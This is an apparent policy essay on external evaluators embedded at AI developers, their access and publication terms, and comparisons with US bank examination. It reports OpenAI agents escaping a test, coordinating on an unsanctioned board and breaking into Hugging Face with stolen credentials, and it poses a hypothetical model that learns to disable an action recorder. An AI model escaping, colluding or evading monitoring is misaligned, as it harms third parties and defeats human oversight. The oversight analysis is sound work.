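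METR's next engagement of this kind followed an attack by OpenAI's agents. From 11 to 13 July, the agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

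METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI brought in the investigators and decided which internal records they could see. They could not query the model involved, as Charnock and colleagues note, so they could not recreate the situation, change one instruction and see whether the model attacked again. Instead, they had to infer the agents' motives from the records. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

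METR disclosed these limits in its own report, so readers could take them into account. An evaluator can disclose such limits only if the developer allows it, and METR's terms varied a good deal over the year.

### What METR could publish

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Report on risks at several developers, February to March | Their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and private information about how they use and monitor AI | Each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose |
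| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a version without safeguards, and unedited reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post |
| Pilot review at OpenAI with Redwood, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR could not disclose the redactions |

The terms in the top row come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also drew on the pilot at Anthropic. METR (2026) began its post on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on independence, disclosing that OpenAI had approved the text. Readers of the note know that something may be missing from the post, but they don't know what or where.

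The pilot review of July and August was separate from the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, where they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers' 61-page report went to OpenAI, and the public received a broad summary.

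Of the three arrangements, this one gave METR the closest view of the company, but it was the least helpful to readers trying to judge the result. Because METR could not independently disclose redactions, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a password or a whole finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The fixed end date also meant that they had not verified OpenAI's later statement that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards.

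### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, the commitment is ongoing, and Amodei considers such evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

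"Employee-like" access needs a benchmark, because no employee sees everything. A salesperson at OpenAI, for example, presumably can't open training records. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. An evaluator could then open whatever an employee would need for the same job, without asking for each item.

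The White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is voluntary and easier to satisfy. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could meet it with an auditor who reads documents but never works alongside its engineers.

OpenAI wrote in November that its new assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro reads this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but the sentence is not enough to support that conclusion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noticed that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and he suspects the company is retreating to the weaker commitment.

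Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. It isn't clear what Accenture may see or publish. Its independence is also open to question, because the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to large firms. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

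### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on Monday 16 November. Their subjects and terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Duration | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | Selected models and training checkpoints (versions saved during training), training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two public reports, subject to redaction |
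| METR | Unclear | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
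| Goodfire | Unclear | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own tools | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

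METR has the most freedom over method. Within the chosen run, it sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it learns more. But it had proposed a wider survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote quoted by thezvi that the agreed scope is "less expansive". Outsiders rarely find out what an evaluator asked for and didn't get. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another review, of OpenAI's monitors, but its scope was still under negotiation.

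Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than oversight, since OpenAI's researchers are its main audience and will use its findings to improve their models. That may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little basis for judging OpenAI. A company that helps debug a training run would also be a poor choice to audit the same run later.

Apollo and Goodfire are being paid for the work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). METR and Transluce are not, though they may accept free computing time or use of OpenAI's models. Refusing a fee removes the financial dependence on the developer that also affects auditors under state law, but METR still needs OpenAI's goodwill to regain access.

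thezvi objects that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though such checks were Amodei's main reason for wanting evaluators inside AI companies. Transluce may come closest in 2027, when it plans to look at how test results affect the decision to release a model.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo has described its agreement in the most detail. OpenAI makes four claims, and Apollo tries to find out whether they are true:

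- Training did not encourage models to subvert their controls.
- Demanding tests do not provoke them to do so.
- Models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

For this, Apollo can read relevant code and datasets and the results of training runs, including the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning. It can also send its own questions to intermediate versions of a model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If the hypothetical model escaped during one of the agreed training runs, Apollo could read the transcripts that the regulator was struggling to get. If it escaped during another run, Apollo would have no right to them, because its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods.

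OpenAI can also withhold material within that scope if sharing it is technically infeasible, endangers security or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data just because the data are unfavourable. That promise matters, but compliance is hard to check, because a training record can be both embarrassing and commercially valuable, and most of what a frontier developer owns counts as intellectual property in some sense. Apollo's public description of the terms mentions no neutral person who would determine OpenAI's real reason for withholding something.

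OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Follow-up questions about confidential information must also go through OpenAI.

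According to Apollo's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information from what Apollo publishes, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

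*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo Research's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. This is a clear improvement on METR's pilot review in July, when the evaluators could not independently disclose a redaction. Apollo can tell readers that one exists and how much it matters.

### One finding from discovery to publication

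Suppose an Apollo evaluator is checking the claim that training did not encourage subversion. She reads 4,000 transcripts from an agreed training run. In 80 of them, the model switched off a tool that recorded its actions. Its average reward was 0.9 in those 80 and 0.6 in the rest.

The difference doesn't yet prove that training encouraged the behaviour, since the model might have switched off the recorder mostly on easy tasks. So she gives the same task to three versions of the model, 200 times each. The early version never switches off the recorder, the middle one does it three times and the late one twelve times. Together with the rewards, this is fairly good evidence that the model learned the habit in training.

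She then talks to an engineer on OpenAI's approved list. He mentions that his team saw the same thing in an earlier run and left the rewards unchanged because a fix would have delayed the model. She asks for the records of that run. OpenAI refuses because the run falls outside the agreed period, so she cannot confirm the engineer's story independently. She asks OpenAI to attest to it, and OpenAI declines.

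Another engineer, who isn't on the list, messages her, offering to explain. She has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. The engineer may drop the matter after learning that the company knows about the message.

| In her draft | The rule that applies | What readers get |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded the model for switching off the recorder | OpenAI can't have a finding redacted just because it is unfavourable | The finding |
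| The transcripts, the tasks and the reward figures | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence | A gap, with her explanation of how it affects their ability to check the finding |
| The team knew and left the rewards unchanged | She needs an attestation or independent proof | A note that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant |
| The earlier run | It lies outside the agreed scope | An entry among the questions she could not assess |

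The public would learn that the training had a fault but not that staff had known about it, which is probably more serious. The note about the missing attestation would not help much, because it could refer to a decision to ignore a danger or to an engineer's vague recollection. She can't say which without revealing what he told her.

There is a decent argument for requiring attestation. An engineer may be wrong about another team's work, and a casual remark is weak evidence for a public accusation. The rule also protects the engineer, because evaluators can't quote him without the company's knowledge. But it gives OpenAI a veto over publishing facts that employees know but nobody has written down. It would be fairer to let an evaluator publish what two employees had told her separately, after giving OpenAI time to correct it. Perhaps that would count as establishing the fact independently,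 but the published wording is unclear on this.

Infobae reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will receive the full reports and can talk directly to the evaluators. The attestation rule restricts what Apollo publishes, so the evaluator could presumably still tell the committee what the engineer told her.

### The dismissal of three researchers

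An engineer's willingness to talk also depends on what has happened to colleagues who did. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies (KJZZ,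 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and also found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It added that it generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything.

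Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what information it thinks the three mishandled, and they say they don't know either. The Wall Street Journal's first report, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, attributed the dismissals to the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further. On either account, what these employees told outsiders was part of the reason they lost their jobs.

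That is enough to worry an employee whom an evaluator wants to interview. In their letter, the researchers warned that the dismissals had discouraged discussion among their former colleagues. The approved list in Apollo's agreement may reassure the people on it, who know they have permission to talk, but it makes a conversation with an evaluator look more like a breach of policy for everyone else. It would help more to guarantee in writing that no employee will be punished for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith.

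### Agreed scopes and the promise of employee-like access

Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Researchers at Nightingale also think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

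Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. According to thezvi, he had asked colleagues why those talks were happening at all, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI responded that embedded evaluations have no common standard yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. It wants each engagement to start with an agreed scope and with access, resources and safety arrangements that fit that scope, to balance depth against security and confidentiality.

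Some of these reasons are good. CNA reports that developers fear an evaluator's staff could take secrets to rivals. An agreed list of systems makes that easier to prevent. Tests on a dangerous model also need planning, as Britain's AI Security Institute found when agents in its own tests reached the open internet. Finally, testing a defined claim gives readers a definite answer, whereas an evaluator who spends four months inside a company without one may report only impressions.

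OpenAI may also have a less public reason, related to litigation. California sued the company the same week, and Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A lawyer defending that case would worry about an outsider collecting candid remarks from engineers, because a court could order the evaluator to hand over her notes. Charnock and colleagues count legal exposure among developers' genuine concerns and suggest agreeing in advance how to handle compelled disclosure.

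None of this shows that the agreements fulfil the promise. OpenAI wrote that evaluators get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers. A scope agreed beforehand is also least useful for following up unexpected findings, which is what embedded evaluators do best. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety organisation, gives an example of why records matter. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only its training data and logs can show whether the developer trained it to pass that test. An evaluator who hadn't thought of that question in November would need OpenAI's permission to pursue it in January.

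The lack of Slack access is harder to judge. Messages between engineers would show whether people had noticed a problem and what they did about it, but they also contain gossip, personnel matters and customers' secrets. Opening only the channels where staff discuss training and incidents would meet most of Von Arx's objection and expose much less of this private material than opening everything.

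Nathan Calvin, who called METR's scope extremely narrow, still considers the collaborations a reasonable step towards broader ones, and Apollo describes its own pilot in similar terms. Whether broader collaborations follow will depend partly on whether the next contracts have to improve on the current ones.

### Proposed rules for access, and who could enforce them

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, six days after the pledges, with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five minimum conditions:

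- Evaluators are independent of the developer and keep editorial control.
- Developers bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
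- Evaluators get the access of "highly privileged employees" for the purposes of the evaluation, including private conversations with relevant staff.

OpenAI's programme meets the condition about several organisations, partly meets the one about transparency, and falls far short of the one about access. The letter also has a tighter redaction rule than Apollo's contract. Developers could redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Apollo's contract uses the term "confidential information", which could cover nearly any internal document.

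The forum cites its AEF-1 standard as an example of how to define such conditions. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio have used it. A shared standard gives an evaluator more leverage in negotiations, because she can ask for the usual terms instead of writing her own, and a developer that refuses them has to explain why it wants an exception. A shared standard would also answer OpenAI's point that no standards exist.

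On 30 September, Apollo Research published its own principles, which it describes as a framework centred on public assessments of specific claims. The developer has to commit to a statement such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", and the evaluator reports whether the evidence supports it. A developer that withholds evidence risks a public report that its claim remains unproven. The weakness is that nobody checks what the developer hasn't claimed. The choice of claims therefore matters as much as the choice of records, and in the November pilot OpenAI had to agree to both.

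Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, would require a developer that refuses access to give the evaluator a specific reason. In Apollo's pilot, by contrast, material outside the agreed scope stays closed without further justification. Under the Charnock rule, OpenAI in the invented case could not refuse to show the evaluator the records of the earlier run merely because of their date. It would have to identify the harm in showing them to her.

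They also note that an embedded assessment can last for a fixed time, for as long as the evaluator needs, or continuously. It can be scheduled, follow an incident, or begin unannounced when the evaluator chooses. They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. Continuous assessment would have let METR and Redwood check OpenAI's fixes.

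An evaluator who is refused access has an appeal only if someone other than the person who refused her can order the developer to give access to the record. The proposals differ a good deal on whether they provide for this.

| Proposal | What it gives a refused evaluator | Who could order access |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Direct contact with the board, and freedom to publish the terms of access | The board, if it chooses to |
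| AEF-1 standard | Defined terms to cite in a dispute | A court or arbitrator, if the contract adopts the terms |
| Apollo's principles | A public assessment of each claim | Nobody |
| GovAI's recommendations | A specific reason, and escalation to a senior employee and then the board | The board, and later perhaps a government body |

Publicity and written reasons put pressure on a developer, but neither is an appeal, and a company willing to accept the embarrassment can keep refusing access. Charnock and colleagues propose an escalation procedure that is closer to an appeal. A serious or unresolved concern would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an oversight body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They wrote this procedure mainly for findings, but a refusal of access that blocks a finding should qualify as an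 unresolved concern.

A company committee that ruled on refused requests for access would give evaluators a quick internal appeal, though not one independent of the company. Apollo's published terms don't provide for such an appeal. Giving OpenAI's committee this job would be a small change, because it can already read Apollo's full reports and question Apollo's evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues propose taking particularly serious concerns to a government body if everything else fails. This would move the decision outside the company only if the body had legal power to demand the records, and the American institute that tests frontier models has no such power. A contract could provide an outside decision sooner by naming an arbitrator to rule on each refused request within a few days. The arbitrator could look at the disputed record in private, which would also address the suspicion that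 companies sometimes cite intellectual property to withhold records that are merely embarrassing.

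## Bank examination and proposals to supervise AI developers in the same way

American bank examiners have the sort of access that embedded evaluators must negotiate with AI companies. They can read a bank's internal records and question its staff year after year, whether or not they suspect anything. Some writers on AI policy want officials to have similar powers over frontier AI developers. Banks' experience suggests that these officials would see a great deal of a developer's internal workings, and that a developer who disagreed with them would have trouble getting anyone to overrule them.

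### How bank examiners work

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve divide the supervision of American banks. Federal law lets examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath without first getting a judge's approval. This power comes from an old principle that a government may inspect the corporations it charters. AI developers don't need a federal charter to operate, as national banks do.

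Regulators usually examine each bank on site once a year, as Hill explained in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015). Some small, healthy banks are on an 18-month cycle, and in September 2026 the agencies extended that cycle to more of them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Examiners read loan files, policies and procedures, then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give it an overall rating, in which they may count anything that bears significantly on the bank's condition, so it isn't an average of the other ratings.

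A rating of 3 or worse often leads to a formal order. Hill cites an estimate that an order costs a bank with $100 million in assets between $750,000 and $1 million. A poor rating can also raise the price of a bank's deposit insurance and limit its growth. A bank that hears its examiner dislikes a practice therefore has good reason to change it before the examiner writes anything down. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results*, by a lawyer who advises banks, recommends disputing a finding before it is written down, when it is easiest to change.

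Few of these disagreements reach a court. Banks can contest formal orders, but regulators almost always win. In *Frontier State Bank v. FDIC* (2012), a federal appeals court held that it could not review the minimum capital level the FDIC had set for the bank, because Congress had left that decision entirely to regulators.

If the hypothetical AI developer were a bank, its examiner would ask for the training transcripts and read them. The developer could still offer its twelve-page summary, but the examiner would be unlikely to accept it in place of the transcripts.

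### The right to appeal inside the agency

In 1993 the OCC created an ombudsman to hear banks' appeals, after bankers complained that they could contest an examiner's decision only with the examiner's own superiors. The first ombudsman, Samuel Golden, usually visited the bank and reconsidered the facts from scratch. His decision bound both sides and could be harsher than the one under appeal.

In 1994 Congress passed a law requiring each banking agency to provide an "independent intra-agency appellate process". "Independent" means only that the official who hears the appeal must not report, directly or indirectly, to the official who made the decision. The agency must also decide appeals quickly, protect banks from retaliation by examiners and appoint an ombudsman to help with complaints.

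These appeals cover examiners' conclusions, such as a rating or the classification of a loan, but not normally what examiners ask to see. According to the FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, when the agency revised its rules in 2026, it refused to let banks appeal over the procedural fairness of an examination. Its reason was that banks could already take such complaints to the head of the examining division or the ombudsman. A bank that thinks an examiner has asked for too many records can therefore only complain informally.

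The rules on evidence also give banks a reason to hand over records. Appeal bodies generally consider only the information examiners had when they made the decision, so a bank that withheld a helpful document may not be able to use it on appeal.

The FDIC has changed its appeals body three times since 2021. In January 2021, it replaced a committee of board members and senior officials with a separate Office of Supervisory Appeals. After a change of leadership, it abolished the office, which had not yet heard any appeals, according to the National Law Review's *FDIC Launches Office of Supervisory Appeals*. In July 2025, the FDIC proposed reviving the office, which reopened on 4 August 2026.

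A panel of three now hears each appeal, and at least one member must have worked in the industry. The panel doesn't defer to the examiners, but the bank has the burden of proof. The panel also can't overturn a decision if that would conflict with FDIC policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026) called this the most independent of the three banking agencies' processes. All three of the first members have worked as FDIC examiners, going by the biographies in ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC relaunches Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026) and the National Law Review. Two have also held senior jobs at banks. The FDIC had rejected a suggestion to bar its former examiners from serving for three years, because that would have made the panels harder to staff.

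In February 2026 the OCC proposed that a three-member board, rather than its ombudsman, decide banks' appeals. The board would not defer to examiners, but one of its members would be the agency's chief national bank examiner, which may not reassure a bank that distrusts examiners. The OCC had not adopted the proposal by mid-2026.

### How often banks appeal, and how often they win

Hill collected appeal decisions up to 2012, some through freedom-of-information requests. The OCC published figures for 2024 in *Bank Appeals Process* (2026).

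| Appeals | Total | Bank won | Mixed result | Examiners upheld | Withdrawn or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC ombudsman, 1994–2012 | 157 | 31 | 32 | 90 | 4 |
| FDIC, 2005–2012 | 58 | 2 | 3 | 35 | 18 |
| Credit union regulator's committee, 1995–2012 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| OCC ombudsman, 2024 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The one credit union that won had appealed over a $5,000 grant. The Federal Reserve decided 25 appeals between 2001 and 2012. The agencies examined thousands of institutions in those years, and even in 2024 only about 1% of OCC-supervised institutions appealed.

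One official at the credit union regulator took the small number of appeals as a sign that examinations were working. That may be partly true, since banks and examiners settle many disputes informally. But in a 2010 survey of credit unions that Hill cites, 21% of respondents said they had wanted to appeal but had not. Two-thirds of those feared retaliation, nearly as many thought an appeal would make no difference, and over a third did not know they could appeal. Unhappy credit unions were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the true shares may be lower.

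The survey measured fear of retaliation, not retaliation itself. There is little public evidence of how often examiners punish a bank for appealing. The OCC's ombudsman has to ask each bank that appeals about retaliation twice, once after the decision and once after the next examination. The ombudsman Hill interviewed had referred a few complaints for further investigation. Fear alone can deter a bank from appealing, because it will face the examiners again next year and some of their ratings depend heavily on judgement. Banks that appealed their ratings to the OCC most often contested the overall and management ratings, which are among the most subjective.

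The low success rates of appeals may mean that examiners are usually right or that reviewers side with colleagues. The OCC thinks its failure to say whether reviewers should defer to examiners has discouraged banks from appealing. If the new FDIC panels, which must not defer to examiners, overturn many more decisions, that would suggest earlier reviewers were too deferential.

It would not always be an improvement if banks won more appeals. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Board overruled a regional Federal Reserve Bank and let Waccamaw Bank count $8.4 million from a share sale as capital. The CLS Blue Sky Blog presents this as a significant success for a bank that appealed, but Waccamaw failed, and the Federal Reserve overhauled its appeals process as a result.

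### Why examinations are secret

An examination report remains the regulator's property after the bank receives it, and a bank that discloses it risks criminal penalties. Hill describes a bank that sent members of Congress copies of its appeal to the FDIC. The FDIC's appeals committee upheld a finding that the bank had broken the confidentiality rules. The credit union regulator banned a director from the industry for disclosing his institution's rating.

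Banks and the public both benefit from some of this secrecy. News of a poor rating could lead depositors to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. Managers are also more likely to admit a weakness if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers won't find out. An AI developer's engineers might likewise explain more frankly how a model had escaped if the supervisor kept their account confidential.

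But secrecy also makes it hard to notice when regulators treat similar banks differently. Hill found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reconsidered appeals from scratch, while the Minneapolis Fed asked only whether the examiners had enough evidence. The Federal Reserve adopted a common standard in 2020. The credit union regulator did not routinely circulate its appeal decisions even among its own staff, so an examiner in one region could not learn from a mistake in another.

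Secrecy conceals lenient examinations too. A bank that receives an unfairly harsh rating knows about it, but if an examiner overlooks a problem or accepts a poor excuse, outsiders may learn of it only after the bank fails. The banking lawyer Tahyar (2025) suggested in testimony to Congress that regulators could release very old examination reports to show how supervision works. An AI supervisor could probably release its reports much sooner, since most details of how a company tested a model matter less once nobody uses it.

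### Peter Wills's case for supervising AI developers

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a GovAI paper by Wills, describes supervision as a combination of broad powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. Wills proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. This condition would serve much the same purpose as a bank's charter. Supervisors would receive regular reports, ask for more if something worried them, interview staff and observe internal meetings. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices between companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

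Supervisors would oversee the whole company, including its unreleased models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also argues that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Covering the whole developer would avoid much of the European argument over whether officials may ask about a model that escapes during internal testing, because it wouldn't matter whether the model was on the market.

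In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that supervisors can hold real power with little accountability. He would therefore allow supervision only under three conditions:

1. No other approach to regulation can achieve the objective.
2. The objective is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion.
3. Supervision could actually achieve it.

He thinks frontier AI meets all three, because the technology changes too quickly for rigid rules, developers know much more about it than governments do, and the possible harm is immense. Because many of the worst risks are still speculative, he also sees an advantage in officials who can watch closely without restricting anything yet.

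### Could fixed rules do the job?

Wills's first condition is not met if legislators could write down what every developer must do and show. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare specific rules with broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and note that rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. A rule might require every developer to keep the transcripts of each large training run for two years and hand them over within five days of an escape. The hypothetical developer would know its duty in advance, and a court could easily tell whether it had complied.

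A rule like that also leaves less room for favouritism, because an official could not accept a summary from a company on good terms with the government and demand full transcripts from a company that criticises the government. After the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, an American developer might value that protection more than flexibility.

Fixed lists go out of date. Before July 2026, few legislators would have thought to require developers to keep messages between AI agents, but investigators needed such messages to understand the attack on Hugging Face. Schuett and colleagues also warn that specific rules can lead companies to meet the requirements without serving their purpose. For example, a developer could keep every required transcript without anyone reading them.

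Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles under close oversight, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and probably moving towards rules over time. Their advice assumes, among other things, that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Judging practices also takes expertise, so a badly staffed regulator might do better with a few simple rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

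Banking regulators have themselves recently moved towards rules. They had long been able to act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, though no regulation defined the term. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC defined it, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026). The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so, or threaten the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. Examiners must support their findings with objective facts. They can also require a bank to correct a less serious problem if it breaks a banking law or could reasonably be expected to cause material harm. Banks don't have to act on examiners' observations about weaknesses below that level.

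Under this definition, examiners must still judge what is "likely" and "material". The definition would also need rewriting for AI, where the main danger is to people outside the company. If supervisors had to show that material harm could reasonably be expected, they might have to ignore an early warning, such as a monitor that misses 2% of a developer's agents but has not yet missed a dangerous one.

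Rules seem sufficient to set which records a developer must keep and how soon it must report an incident. They work less well for choosing which of a million transcripts to read, or for recognising a danger nobody has described before. Wills's first condition is therefore easier to accept for the power to investigate than for all the powers he would give supervisors. It is also too early to say the alternatives have failed, since the European Union's enforcement powers date only from August 2026 and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

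### Do the benefits outweigh the risks of discretion?

Wills acknowledges that supervisors might act arbitrarily, defer too much to the industry, gradually widen their remit or become a target for hackers. He doesn't think these risks are reason enough to reject his proposal.

Credit unions' fear of retaliation is a reason for more caution. Wills expects companies to cooperate because openness can earn them lighter oversight. But a supervisor with that discretion can also penalise a company for arguing, and the company may be unable to tell the penalty from an honest judgement. An AI supervisor could do more damage by delaying a release than an examiner does by lowering a rating, since the developer might lose its lead over competitors.

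The case for giving supervisors discretion is stronger for reading a developer's records than for blocking its products. A supervisor who reads too many transcripts wastes some of the developer's staff time and risks leaks. If the supervisor wrongly delays a model, the developer may permanently lose customers, and people who would have benefited from the model lose out. Legislators could give supervisors wide discretion to read records but require reasons and a quick outside review before they stop a release. The law would need an exception for urgent danger.

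### Would supervision work?

Even for banks, nobody has good evidence on how well supervision works. Tahyar told Congress that there were no overall studies of its effectiveness. Supervisors may prevent many failures that never become news, but the publicized failures cast doubt on their work. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not ensured that it promptly fixed those they found. Supervisors already had access to the bank's records, so more access alone would not have been enough.

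In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, Bennett argues that AI regulators need to watch companies continuously and get to know each one well. He sees stationing officials in a company's offices, as at American nuclear plants, as only one way to do this. An official who has followed a company for years would be more likely to notice that a monitor had stopped flagging anything. But long contact also makes capture more likely, especially if the company pays several times her salary. Moving officials between companies every few years would reduce that risk, but some of what they had learned would be lost.

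Wills suggests that governments can attract experts with the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. Governments have had some success at this, notably in Britain. But the American institute that tests frontier models has little money, and even a generous budget would not immediately produce enough people who can find the problems in a training run.

### Public examiners or private auditors

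Governments short of experts could leave more of the work to private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American auditing systems and found that public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, companies' claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials help design audits, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only oversee the auditors.

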